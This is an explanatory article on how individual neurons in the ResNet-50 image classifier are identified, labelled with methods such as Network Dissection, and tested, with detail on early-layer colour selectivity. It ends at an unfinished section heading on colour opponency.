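# What individual neurons in ResNet-50 respond to, layer by layer, and how descriptions of them are tested

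## ResNet-50 and what counts as a neuron in it

ResNet-50 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as one of a family of image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers, and a combination of six networks from that family won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. The network takes in a colour photograph and returns 1,000 scores, one for each category, such as tench, goldfish or great white shark. In between, it computes a long series of intermediate results, grouped into channels. Researchers have spent years examining these channels one at a time to find what in a picture makes each one respond, and they usually call a channel a neuron.

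Researchers chose ResNet-50 partly because it is famous. Victoria Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* in 2025 that an analysis by *Nature* had found the ResNet paper to be the most-cited scientific paper of the 21st century. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, describe residual networks as the default architecture in studies and the usual baseline for new designs. Anyone can download a trained copy of ResNet-50, and with 25.6 million parameters it is small by current standards. Its use in earlier work is another reason to choose it, since a new method for describing neurons is easiest to compare with older ones on the same network. Researchers were still using it in 2026. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) treats ResNet-50 as a benchmark and analyses it channel by channel, and *Local learning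 is all you need* (2026) notes its wide use in research that compares artificial networks with brains.

### Training sets and copies

Most of the ResNet-50s in this literature were trained on one of two image collections. ImageNet, in the version that He and colleagues used, has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. Places365 has photographs of scenes in 365 categories, so a network trained on it needs only 365 outputs. The training set affects what neurons learn to detect, because detecting bridges and dams helps a network classify scenes but doesn't help it classify dog breeds.

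"ResNet-50" names a design shared by many different trained networks, even among those trained on ImageNet. *resnet50*, a documentation page for PyTorch's torchvision library, lists two sets of ImageNet weights. The older set classifies 76.13% of validation images correctly, and the newer set 80.858%. Wightman and colleagues compared training recipes for the unmodified design and list accuracies from 75.3% to 80.4%. Training also starts from random weights, so neuron 589 in one trained network has no particular relation to neuron 589 in another, and a claim about a numbered neuron holds only for one set of weights.

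### One image, step by step

The network receives an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel. Its first step, conv1, is a convolution, which applies small blocks of learned weights called filters. Each conv1 filter spans 7 by 7 pixels and all three colours, so it has 147 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch has high values where the filter has positive weights and low values where it has negative ones. The network then shifts the filter by two pixels (the "stride") and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image.

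The result is a grid of 112 by 112 numbers, the filter's activation map. Each number is the strength of the filter's response at one position. conv1 has 64 filters, so it produces 64 channels, each with its own map. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) follows earlier work in using "neuron" to mean a whole channel. By this definition, conv1 has 64 neurons.

Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales each channel to keep its values in a workable range, and ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") replaces every negative value with zero. After a ReLU, a neuron's value at a given position is either zero or positive, and the neuron is active there if the value is positive.

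A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and halves the grid to 56 by 56. Four stages come next, layer1 to layer4 in torchvision's naming. Each "layer" in this sense is a stack of several blocks, and each block holds several convolutions. As the image passes through the stages the maps shrink and the channels multiply:

| Part | Blocks | Channels | Activation map | Width of the image patch that can affect one value |
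|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | none | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 pixels |
| layer1 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 35 pixels |
| layer2 | 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 91 pixels |
| layer3 | 6 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 267 pixels |
| layer4 | 3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 427 pixels |
| avgpool | none | 2,048 | 1 × 1 | whole image |
| fc | none | 1,000 | 1 × 1 | whole image |

The patch widths follow by arithmetic from the filter sizes and strides in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*. They put a ceiling on what a neuron can respond to. No conv1 neuron can be a dog detector, because seven pixels do not hold a dog; an edge or a patch of colour is about the limit. By the end of layer3 the patch is wider than the image itself, so at least the central values of the map can depend on everything in the picture. (They need not. The figure is a maximum, and the weights may favour a much smaller region.)

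After layer4, avgpool replaces each 7 by 7 map with its average, which leaves 2,048 numbers. The last part, fc, computes 1,000 weighted sums of those numbers, one per class. Unlike a hidden neuron, each fc neuron has a known meaning, the network's score for one named class, so researchers can check a description of the neuron against that class.

### Inside a block

The four stages contain 16 blocks of the same general design, which He and colleagues call a bottleneck. A block in the middle of layer3 receives 1,024 channels. A 1 by 1 convolution, whose filters cover a single position and therefore only mix channels, reduces them to 256. A 3 by 3 convolution works on those 256, which takes less computation than working on all 1,024, and another 1 by 1 convolution expands the result back to 1,024. The three convolutions in each of the 16 blocks, plus conv1 and fc, make up the 50 layers in the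 name.

The block does not simply hand on the result of its three convolutions. It first adds its own input back in:

y = ReLU(F(x) + x)

Here x is the block's input, F is the three convolutions with their normalisation and the ReLUs between them, and y is the block's output. The skip connection is the path that carries x around the convolutions.

Kaiming He and colleagues added skip connections because deeper networks were doing worse than shallower ones, even on their training images. Without skip connections, their 34-layer network had a higher training error than their 18-layer one, and its validation error was 28.54%, compared with 27.94%. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had just copied their input, but training had trouble finding that solution. A skip connection makes copying easy, because the network only has to push F towards zero. With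 the connections in place, the 34-layer network's validation error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.88%. ResNet-50 reached 22.85% in the same kind of test.

The addition only works if x and F(x) have the same shape. In the first block of each of the four stages they don't, because F(x) has more channels than x (and, from layer2 onwards, a grid half the size). The skip connection in these blocks therefore passes x through its own 1 by 1 convolution before the sum. PyTorch's version halves the grid in the block's 3 by 3 convolution, while the original by He and colleagues halves it in the first 1 by 1 convolution. Engineers call PyTorch's version ResNet V1.5.

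### Which number is the neuron?

In conv1 and in the two narrower convolutions inside a block, a neuron is one filter applied everywhere, but the skip connection makes each channel of a block's output a sum that involves more than one filter. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes this sum as running "channel-for-channel and pixel-for-pixel". Channel 300 at the output of a layer3 block is therefore channel 300 of the input plus the output of the block's own filter number 300, with negative totals set to zero. Each later block adds its contribution to the same channel. By the end of layer3, channel 300 combines contributions from seven filters, one from each of the six blocks and one from the convolution on the first block's skip connection.

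*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) names three places where one can read such a channel: In (what arrives over the skip connection), Pre (the block's own contribution, before the sum) and Post (the sum after its ReLU). The three can respond to different things. In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) measured how much they differ in this smaller relative of ResNet-50. For each channel, he synthesised one image that strongly activated the input and another that strongly activated the block's contribution. He then divided the output's response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means that the input pattern passed through mostly intact, a low ratio means that the block overwrote it, and a ratio near 1 means that the output responds to either pattern.

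All three outcomes occurred. The last block and the blocks that change the number of channels mostly overwrote their input, while the others showed a wider spread of outcomes. In some of the mixed channels, the input seemed to carry a small version of a pattern and the block a larger one, so the sum responded to the pattern at both sizes. Longon warns that his test for this probably lets in false positives. ResNet-18 has simpler blocks, with two convolutions each, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions in ResNet-50. But the addition works the same way in both networks, so in ResNet-50 too, a description that fits channel 300 after one block may be wrong two blocks later.

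If a block output can combine two patterns of different sizes, it can presumably also combine two unrelated patterns, even when each contributing filter has a single clear preference. This may be relevant to polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several unrelated things.

Most work on ResNet-50 studies neurons at block outputs. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) counts every channel after the final ReLU of every block, a total of 15,104 neurons. Counting only the channels at conv1 and the ends of the four stages gives 3,904, and counting the output of every convolution filter in the network gives 26,560. A statement such as "a third of the neurons respond to textures" therefore means little unless the reader knows which neurons were counted.

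### How researchers look at a neuron

An activation map has up to 12,544 values, too many to compare across thousands of images. Researchers often reduce each map to one number, the pooled activation. Oikarinen and Weng use the mean of the map; the maximum is the common alternative. The mean favours patterns that spread over the picture, such as grass, while the maximum can pick up a small object in one corner.

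Avgpool averages each layer4 map, so a mean-pooled layer4 neuron is the same quantity as the avgpool neuron with the same number. *LINE* (2026), a study of automatic descriptions, seems to include one such pair. Its examples from layer4 and avgpool of a Places365-trained ResNet-50 list neuron 589 twice, both times with the label "rapeseed" and a 99th-percentile activation of 1.26. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) treats the 2,048 avgpool values as the network's units.

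To find out what raises a neuron's activation, researchers run a large set of images, called the probing set, through the network and record the neuron's response to each. The probing set doesn't have to be the training set, and many methods don't need it to be labelled. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images are a common choice. Oikarinen and Weng combined them with Broden, a collection of images with concept labels down to the pixel. Other researchers use Broden to score how far a neuron's active region overlaps a labelled one, a measure called intersection over union (IoU).

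A neuron's top-activating images are the ones that produce its highest activations, and a row of them is the most familiar way to illustrate what a neuron responds to. Oikarinen and Weng print five per neuron, and Longon prints nine. Such a row is quick to read, but it is easy to infer too much from it. Five images out of 50,000 are the top 0.01%, and a neuron may respond to quite different things at moderate activations, which are far more frequent. The row also cannot show anything that is missing from the probing set.

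Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a probing set because it generates an image to activate the neuron. The procedure starts from an arbitrary image, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints the result tends towards noise, so practitioners add penalties and small random shifts that favour smoother, more legible images. They also have to decide whether to maximise a whole channel or only its central position. Longon distinguishes the two and bases his measurements on images for the central position. Where a ReLU outputs zero, small changes to the pixels don't change the output and the procedure has no direction to follow, so he optimised the value just before the ReLU.

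### Other names for the same parts

Papers use different names for ResNet-50's stages. Torchvision's names, layer1 to layer4, make the best common reference because anyone can check them against public code. He and colleagues call these four stages conv2_x to conv5_x. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, number five stages from f1 to f5, counting conv1 as the first. Ranadive and colleagues call the four stages modules 4 to 7, numbering the network's parts from zero in the order of PyTorch's code. Conv1, its normalisation, its ReLU and the pooling step are 0 to 3, so layer1 is 4.

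| torchvision | He and colleagues | Islam and colleagues | Ranadive and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | conv1 | f1 | stem |
| layer1 | conv2_x | f2 | module 4 |
| layer2 | conv3_x | f3 | module 5 |
| layer3 | conv4_x | f4 | module 6 |
| layer4 | conv5_x | f5 | module 7 |
| avgpool | average pool | none | none |
| fc | 1000-d fc | none | FC |

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) adds the names "pre-pool" for the output of layer4 and "post-pool" for avgpool. Readers are most likely to confuse the names of individual blocks. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) examines ResNet-50 up to "conv3_1", the first block of layer2. In torchvision, which numbers blocks from zero, that block is layer2.0, and layer3.1 is the second block of the next stage.

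## Matching neurons to labelled concepts with Network Dissection

Someone still has to look at each neuron's top-activating images and decide what they share. This is slow for a layer of 2,048 neurons, and two people may describe the same neuron differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this step. It ran networks on images that already had labels, most of them pixel by pixel, and gave each neuron the label whose area best matched the area where the neuron was most active. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to more networks and discussed its biases.

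### The labelled images

The probing set is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled dataset". Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing image collections. They added the colour labels by computer, giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Kind of label | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
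| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Network Dissection merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and top, and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. It reports 1,197 concepts, but the rows of the table add up to 1,376, presumably because some words occur under more than one kind. Only 58 of the 1,376 entries are colours or textures, so the vocabulary has few labels for the patterns that early layers respond to.

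### From activation map to label

Network Dissection first runs every Broden image through the network and collects the neuron's activation maps. It then computes a threshold that only 0.5% of the values in all these maps exceed. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so a neuron with weak activations has about as much active area as a neuron with strong ones. The 0.5% applies to positions rather than images. A layer4 map in ResNet-50 has 49 positions, so on average about one position exceeds the threshold for every four images.

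The activation map is much coarser than the label mask, so the method enlarges it to the same size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels at or above the threshold form the neuron's mask. In layer4, each position in the original map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 input pixels, so the mask is too coarse to trace the outline of a small part such as an ear.

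The score compares the neuron's mask M with the label mask L for a concept:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here k is the neuron, c is the concept, and the sums run over the images x. The numerator counts pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. The counts are summed before dividing, so each neuron gets one score per concept for the whole collection, and a cat that fails to activate the neuron lowers the neuron's score for "cat". The sums leave out images without labels of the relevant kind, since an image without part labels provides no evidence about parts.

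Network Dissection labels each neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector for the concept. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector. Ten dog detectors therefore count as one unique detector. The 0.04 threshold is a choice, and later work sometimes uses 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the counts but not the networks' ranking.

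### What a pass means

An IoU of 0.04 is low. Suppose a neuron's active regions add up to 1,000 pixels across the collection, cats cover 4,000 pixels, and the two overlap in 200 pixels. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/4,800, or about 0.042. The neuron counts as a cat detector even though 80% of its active region lies outside any cat and it misses 95% of the cat pixels.

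The pass is still meaningful, because the neuron overlaps cats ten times as much as it would by chance. If 1,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the total, the total is 200,000 pixels, and cats cover 2% of it. A neuron unrelated to cats would therefore overlap them in about 2% of its 1,000 active pixels, or 20 pixels. By the same arithmetic, an unrelated neuron should have an IoU of about 0.005 at most, whatever the size of the concept, though the best of a thousand concepts will score higher than a typical one. A pass is therefore good evidence that the concept is far more common where the neuron is most active than elsewhere, but poor evidence that the neuron mainly responds to that concept.

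A neuron can also fail the IoU threshold because its concept covers too many pixels. Suppose a neuron's active region consists entirely of grey pixels, and grey fills a quarter of all the pixels in the collection. The active region covers at most 0.5% of all pixels, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/25 = 0.02, which is too low to pass.

Two neurons from other networks show that a neuron with a low IoU may still detect its labelled concept well, or may have a label that is too narrow. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a neuron in VGG-16, an older image classifier, that matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. They applied a single threshold to its peak activation to detect aeroplanes in ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, and achieved 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.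 Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, show a neuron in AlexNet with the label "spiralled" and an IoU of 0.057. Its top-activating images include car wheels and clocks. The neuron seems to respond to circular patterns in general, for which "spiralled" is the nearest word in Broden.

### The check by human raters

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, which they had trained on the scene collection Places205. They started from descriptions collected in an earlier study, in which three people looked at each neuron's top image patches and each wrote a short phrase. The most common phrase became the neuron's description, or the most confident one if the three disagreed. The neuron counted as interpretable if further raters accepted that description.

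A new group of raters then saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted, together with a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and the raters did not know which. Zhou and colleagues break the results down by layer and by kind of concept:

| AlexNet, trained on Places205 | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
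|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable neurons | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| of which colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Raters accept the human phrase | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
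| Raters accept the Network Dissection label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

This table is the source of the common claim that early layers of image classifiers respond to colours and textures and late layers to objects. The first and last layers fit that claim. Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 interpretable neurons in conv1 but only 35 of 194 in conv5, where objects account for 114. But the change comes early, since conv3, the middle layer, already has 109 object neurons, compared with 108 colour and texture neurons combined. The number of texture neurons also keeps increasing until conv4.

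The bottom row covers only the neurons that people had already found interpretable, so the automatic labels did less well across each layer than its percentages suggest. In conv5, raters accepted the labels for 71% of 194 neurons, which is about 138 neurons, or 54% of the layer. In conv1, they accepted the labels for 37% of 57, which is about 21 neurons, or 22% of the layer. They accepted only 26% of the texture labels in conv1 and 39% in conv5, compared with 75% of the object labels in conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to the vocabulary, because Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of its neurons well.

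### Are single neurons special?

Labelling neurons one at a time makes sense only if single neurons match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do. Earlier research had suggested that they don't. A layer with 256 neurons produces 256 numbers at each position, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A mixture, such as 0.3 times the first neuron minus 0.1 times the second, is another direction in that space. If most directions match concepts, finding a neuron that matches one doesn't show that single neurons are special.

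Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 neurons of AlexNet's conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them, at right angles to one another. This rotation of the space loses no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. When they dissected the mixtures as if they were neurons, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. So in this layer, single neurons match Broden's concepts much more often than random directions do.

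To check whether the rotated layer was still as useful, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above it on Places365. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the network didn't need concept-matching neurons to classify scenes well. The researchers also noticed that a few mixtures of neurons looked convincing in their top-activating images, for instance as head detectors, but had a lower IoU over the whole collection than the best single neuron.

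Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and the number of interpretable neurons again fell. They proposed that the ReLU ties the computation to individual channels because it zeroes negative values channel by channel. Reordering the channels or multiplying them by positive numbers gives the same result before or after the ReLU, but a general rotation does not, because a mixture of two channels can be negative when neither channel is. If so, removing the ReLU should make individual channels less special.

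To test the prediction, they trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable neurons in this network, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this ReLU. These results support the theory, but the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable neurons to begin with, so there were fewer for a rotation to remove.

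When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the number of detectors dropped sharply. They suspected that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate the axes of its representations during training. But it doesn't prevent concept-matching neurons from forming, since ResNets use it throughout and a ResNet ranked highest in their comparison of architectures.

Beating random directions is also a weak test, because carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than neurons do. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) searches for such directions without using labels, then names them with Network Dissection, which works for any direction. One of the networks it studies is a ResNet-50 trained on Moments in Time, a collection of short videos of actions. The directions it finds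 often score substantially better than those from standard techniques such as principal component analysis. This compares methods for finding directions, so it doesn't show how far single neurons fall short of the best available directions.

### Dissections of ResNet-50

The ResNet in the original comparison was ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues ranked the last convolutional layers of five architectures by unique detectors, with ResNet-152 first, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The ranking partly reflects size, because ResNet-152 has 2,048 neurons in that layer, eight times as many as AlexNet, and so more chances to match a concept. VGG-16 had the most unique detectors relative to its number of neurons. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues attributed this to scenes containing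 many objects, which makes detecting objects useful to a scene classifier. In the ResNet-152 trained on Places365, object and scene detectors became more numerous in the higher layers, as in AlexNet. A scene-trained ResNet-50 seems likely to show the same trends, but these results come from the larger network.

Several later studies applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50 itself, mostly to compare copies trained in different ways. They report overall trends more than layer-by-layer tables.

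Chen and colleagues did the broadest dissection. They covered conv1 and the ends of layer1 to layer4 in the older torchvision copy, 3,904 neurons in all, and labelled each neuron with the concept that had the highest IoU. In this standard network, 127 neurons (about 3%) were labelled as colour detectors. In a copy trained adversarially, on images with small changes designed to fool the network, about 10% of the neurons had shifted from objects and parts to colours and textures. A copy trained on images with scrambled textures also had more colour and texture neurons and fewer object and part neurons than the standard network. Further training on ordinary ImageNet images moved it back towards objects and parts. The mix of concepts therefore depends on the training images as much as on the network's design.

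Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether a smaller network is easier to interpret, looking only at layer4. They trained three copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starts, then repeatedly removed 20% of each copy's remaining weights and retrained the rest from an early point in training. Removing weights did not make the neurons clearer at any stage. The number of neurons with an IoU above 0.05 hardly changed until only 16.8% of the weights were left, and then it declined together with accuracy.

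Their data also show how stable a label is. After they had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable neurons were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still had the same label. Multiplied together, that is a little over half. (The pruned copies started retraining from the same early weights, unlike two independently trained networks.)

*UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compared layer4 in copies of the network trained with and without class labels. A copy trained without labels using MoCo v2, a method in which the network learns to recognise two altered versions of one photograph as a pair, had more detectors than the ordinary supervised copy. Adding class labels to the same kind of training increased the number of detectors further. The number of *unique* detectors followed no clear trend and peaked when 10% of the images had labels.

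This differs from Bau and colleagues' older results on AlexNet, in which networks trained without class labels contained many texture detectors but few object detectors. Both the network and the training method had changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. But it does rule out the explanation that neurons match concepts because people supplied the class names.

### What the labels leave out

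Network Dissection can only label neurons with concepts in the Broden dataset. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a neuron might detect but Broden has no label for. A neuron that detects the legs of wooden stools would get a low IoU for "chair" and might not count as a detector at all. Other neurons get labels that are close but odd. Human raters described one AlexNet neuron as detecting "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk".

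Network Dissection also gives each neuron only one label, however many concepts it matches. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, neuron 225 is active on both horses and dogs, and neuron 759 on both white ellipsoids and jets. Using a deliberately loose criterion, an IoU of at least 0.01, Chen and colleagues found that each AlexNet neuron matched 26 concepts on average. Dai and colleagues suspect that the one-label limit explains their muddled result for unique detectors, because a neuron that detects two concepts adds only the stronger one to the count.

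The third limit is the threshold, because the label describes only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. Zhou and colleagues varied this share from 0.25% to 4% and found that with wider shares, more neurons counted as detectors of colours and other general properties. One neuron labelled "painting" and another labelled "horse" at the usual threshold were both best labelled "brown" at a looser one. Neither label is wrong for either neuron, since both neurons apparently respond moderately to brown things and most strongly to particular brown things, but a single label describes only one of these responses.

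### Larger vocabularies and combined labels

Labelling pixels by hand is expensive, so one extension of the method uses a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which concept. Bau and colleagues did this in 2020 for VGG-16 (not ResNet-50), with 1,825 concepts and a threshold that kept the top 1% of activations. Because a segmentation model can label any photograph, they could use validation images from the network's own data set instead of a special collection. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Neurons two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

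However, the reference itself contains mistakes. The segmentation model's average IoU against human labels was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a neuron may score badly because the model missed the object. The model's vocabulary is larger than Broden's but covers only objects, parts, materials and colours, with no textures or scenes, so it would be a poor choice for early layers.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) labels neurons without pixel masks. It compares them with text embeddings, the numerical codes that a model assigns to words and phrases, and then groups the labels into broader categories. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, the largest groups were dogs (146 neurons), insects (34), food (32) and birds (31). The paper calls this grouping Network Dissection, but the method doesn't test overlap, so these counts aren't comparable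 with counts of neurons above an IoU of 0.04.

None of this helps with neurons that match several concepts. For those, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed compositional explanations in 2020, in which the label is a logical formula instead of a single word. The formula "horse OR dog" covers every pixel that has either label, AND keeps the pixels that have both, and NOT takes the pixels without the label. The IoU calculation stays the same. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active pixels, horses and dogs cover 1,000 pixels each without overlapping, and the active pixels include 400 of each. Either word alone gives 400/1,600 = 0.25, while "horse OR dog" gives 800/2,200 = 0.36.

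A formula can also make a label narrower. In the earlier cat example, suppose that half of the 4,000 cat pixels are black and that the neuron is active on none of the black ones. "Cat AND NOT black" then scores 200/2,800 = 0.071, up from 0.042 for "cat" alone. Searching for the best formula is difficult because there are so many candidates. Broden's 1,197 concepts form 715,806 pairs, not counting the choice between AND and OR, so the search keeps only the best few formulas at each length and extends those.

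A longer formula has more freedom to fit the mask, so part of any gain in IoU comes from length alone. Formulas can also mislead because the same structure can describe different kinds of neurons, which IoU does not distinguish. "Horse OR dog" may describe a neuron that responds to four-legged animals in general, for which the vocabulary has no word, while "snow OR keyboard" would suggest a neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

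## Early layers: colours, edges and simple patterns

Conv1 is the only convolution in ResNet-50 that works directly on pixels, so only its filters can be viewed as pictures. Rescaling a filter's 147 weights to the range of pixel values produces a 7 by 7 pixel colour image. This image shows what the neuron responds to, because among patches of equal contrast, the one that matches the weights produces the largest sum. Layer1 filters can't be viewed this way because their weights apply to 64 or more channels instead of three colours.

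A few kinds of filter are easy to recognise from their weights. An edge filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, while a grating filter has alternating stripes of both. A filter with equal weights for all three colours at every position responds only to brightness, while one with positive weights for some colours and negative weights for others responds to a contrast between them.

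*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) describes these patterns in VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. VGG-M's first layer detects edges at various angles, widths and colours, and its second layer detects textures, blobs, bars and curves. VGG-M is a reasonable guide to the start of ResNet-50 because its neurons take input from image patches of similar size. The patches are 7 pixels wide in VGG-M's first layer, as in ResNet-50's conv1, and 27 pixels wide in its second layer, compared with up to 35 at the end of ResNet-50's layer1.

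### Measuring colour selectivity

Beyond conv1, researchers have to infer a neuron's preferred colours from its responses. Rafegas and colleagues start with the neuron's top-activating images and crop each one to the patch that feeds into the neuron. They then average up to 100 crops whose activations are at least 70% of the neuron's highest, giving more weight to crops with stronger activations. The average has a red blob in the middle if most of the crops do, but it tends towards grey if their colours differ.

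The colour selectivity index measures how colourful this average is:

α = (1/90) · arccos( b · v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) )

Each pixel of the averaged image is a point in a colour space with one axis for intensity, from dark to light, and two for colour. The vector v is the direction in which the pixels vary most, and b is the intensity axis. The arccos term is the angle between them in degrees. The index is 0 when the pixels vary only from black to white (an angle of 0°) and 1 when they vary between red and green of equal intensity (90°). The calculation of v gives more weight to pixels where the crops agree, so a small but consistent patch of colour still affects the index.

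The index can be misleadingly low or high. A neuron that responds to both red and green things may have a greyish average and a low index, even if it ignores grey things. A neuron that detects the shape of strawberries will have a red average and a high index, even if a grey strawberry would activate it just as much.

Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, use another version of the index that avoids the strawberry problem. It compares the neuron's activations for its top images, w, with its activations for greyscale copies of them, w′:

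CSI = 1 − Σ w′ / Σ w

If the activations add up to 80 in colour and 20 in greyscale, the index is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. This version measures the effect of removing colour, whereas the angle only describes the colours in the images.

### How colour selectivity changes with depth

Using the angle, Rafegas and colleagues found that 40% of VGG-M's neurons were colour-selective in the first layer, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. By these percentages, the number of colour-selective neurons still rises from about 38 in the first layer to about 100 in each of the last three, because the layers grow from 96 to 512 neurons.

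These shares are much higher than the 3% of ResNet-50 neurons that Chen and colleagues labelled as colour detectors with Network Dissection. The studies used different networks and also defined colour neurons differently. A neuron that responds only to red edges is colour-selective, but it may match Broden's label for red areas poorly.

The colours that neurons prefer also change with depth. According to *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, the colour-responsive neurons in AlexNet's first layer are broadly tuned to just two directions in colour space. *Color Representation in CNNs* reports that a trained network covers a wider range of hues beyond its first layer. The range narrows again in late layers. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, found that the hues preferred in the late layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19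 fall mainly between blue and orange.

Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, studied how whole layers of ResNet-50, rather than single neurons, represent colour. They showed the network 50 objects, each in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation. For each object, they correlated a layer's activations for every pair of colours. These 66 correlations show which colours produce similar activations in that layer. They checked whether this pattern was the same for different objects.

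Taylor and Xu found that in ResNet-50's early layers, the pattern of responses to different colours was nearly the same across shapes, so these layers represent colour almost independently of shape. The patterns diverged in later layers, even for plain silhouettes or simple bars at different angles. The divergence was much smaller in 100 untrained copies of the network, so most of it comes from training. It doesn't depend on objects having typical colours, such as yellow bananas, because it also appeared in a copy trained on images repainted in the styles of random paintings.

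This makes a plain colour label more plausible for an early neuron than for a late one, but it doesn't prove that any neuron responds to colour alone. If conv1 had a red-edge neuron for every angle, the layer as a whole could represent colour independently of shape, even though each of these neurons responded to a combination of the two.

Taylor and Xu measured how much the activations in each layer of ResNet-50 differed when the same object was shown in different colours, and saw no obvious trend across the layers. AlexNet and VGG-19 did show trends, but in opposite directions. The share of colour-selective neurons falls with depth in VGG-M, but it may not do so in ResNet-50.

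Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues measured single neurons in ResNet-50, but only in the last block of copies trained on four small image collections. They sorted the neurons into four groups by colour selectivity and switched off one group at a time. This never lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than about 2%, while the largest loss in VGG-16 was 21%. These copies may rely little on colour, or the remaining neurons may carry enough of the same information.

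### Colour opponency

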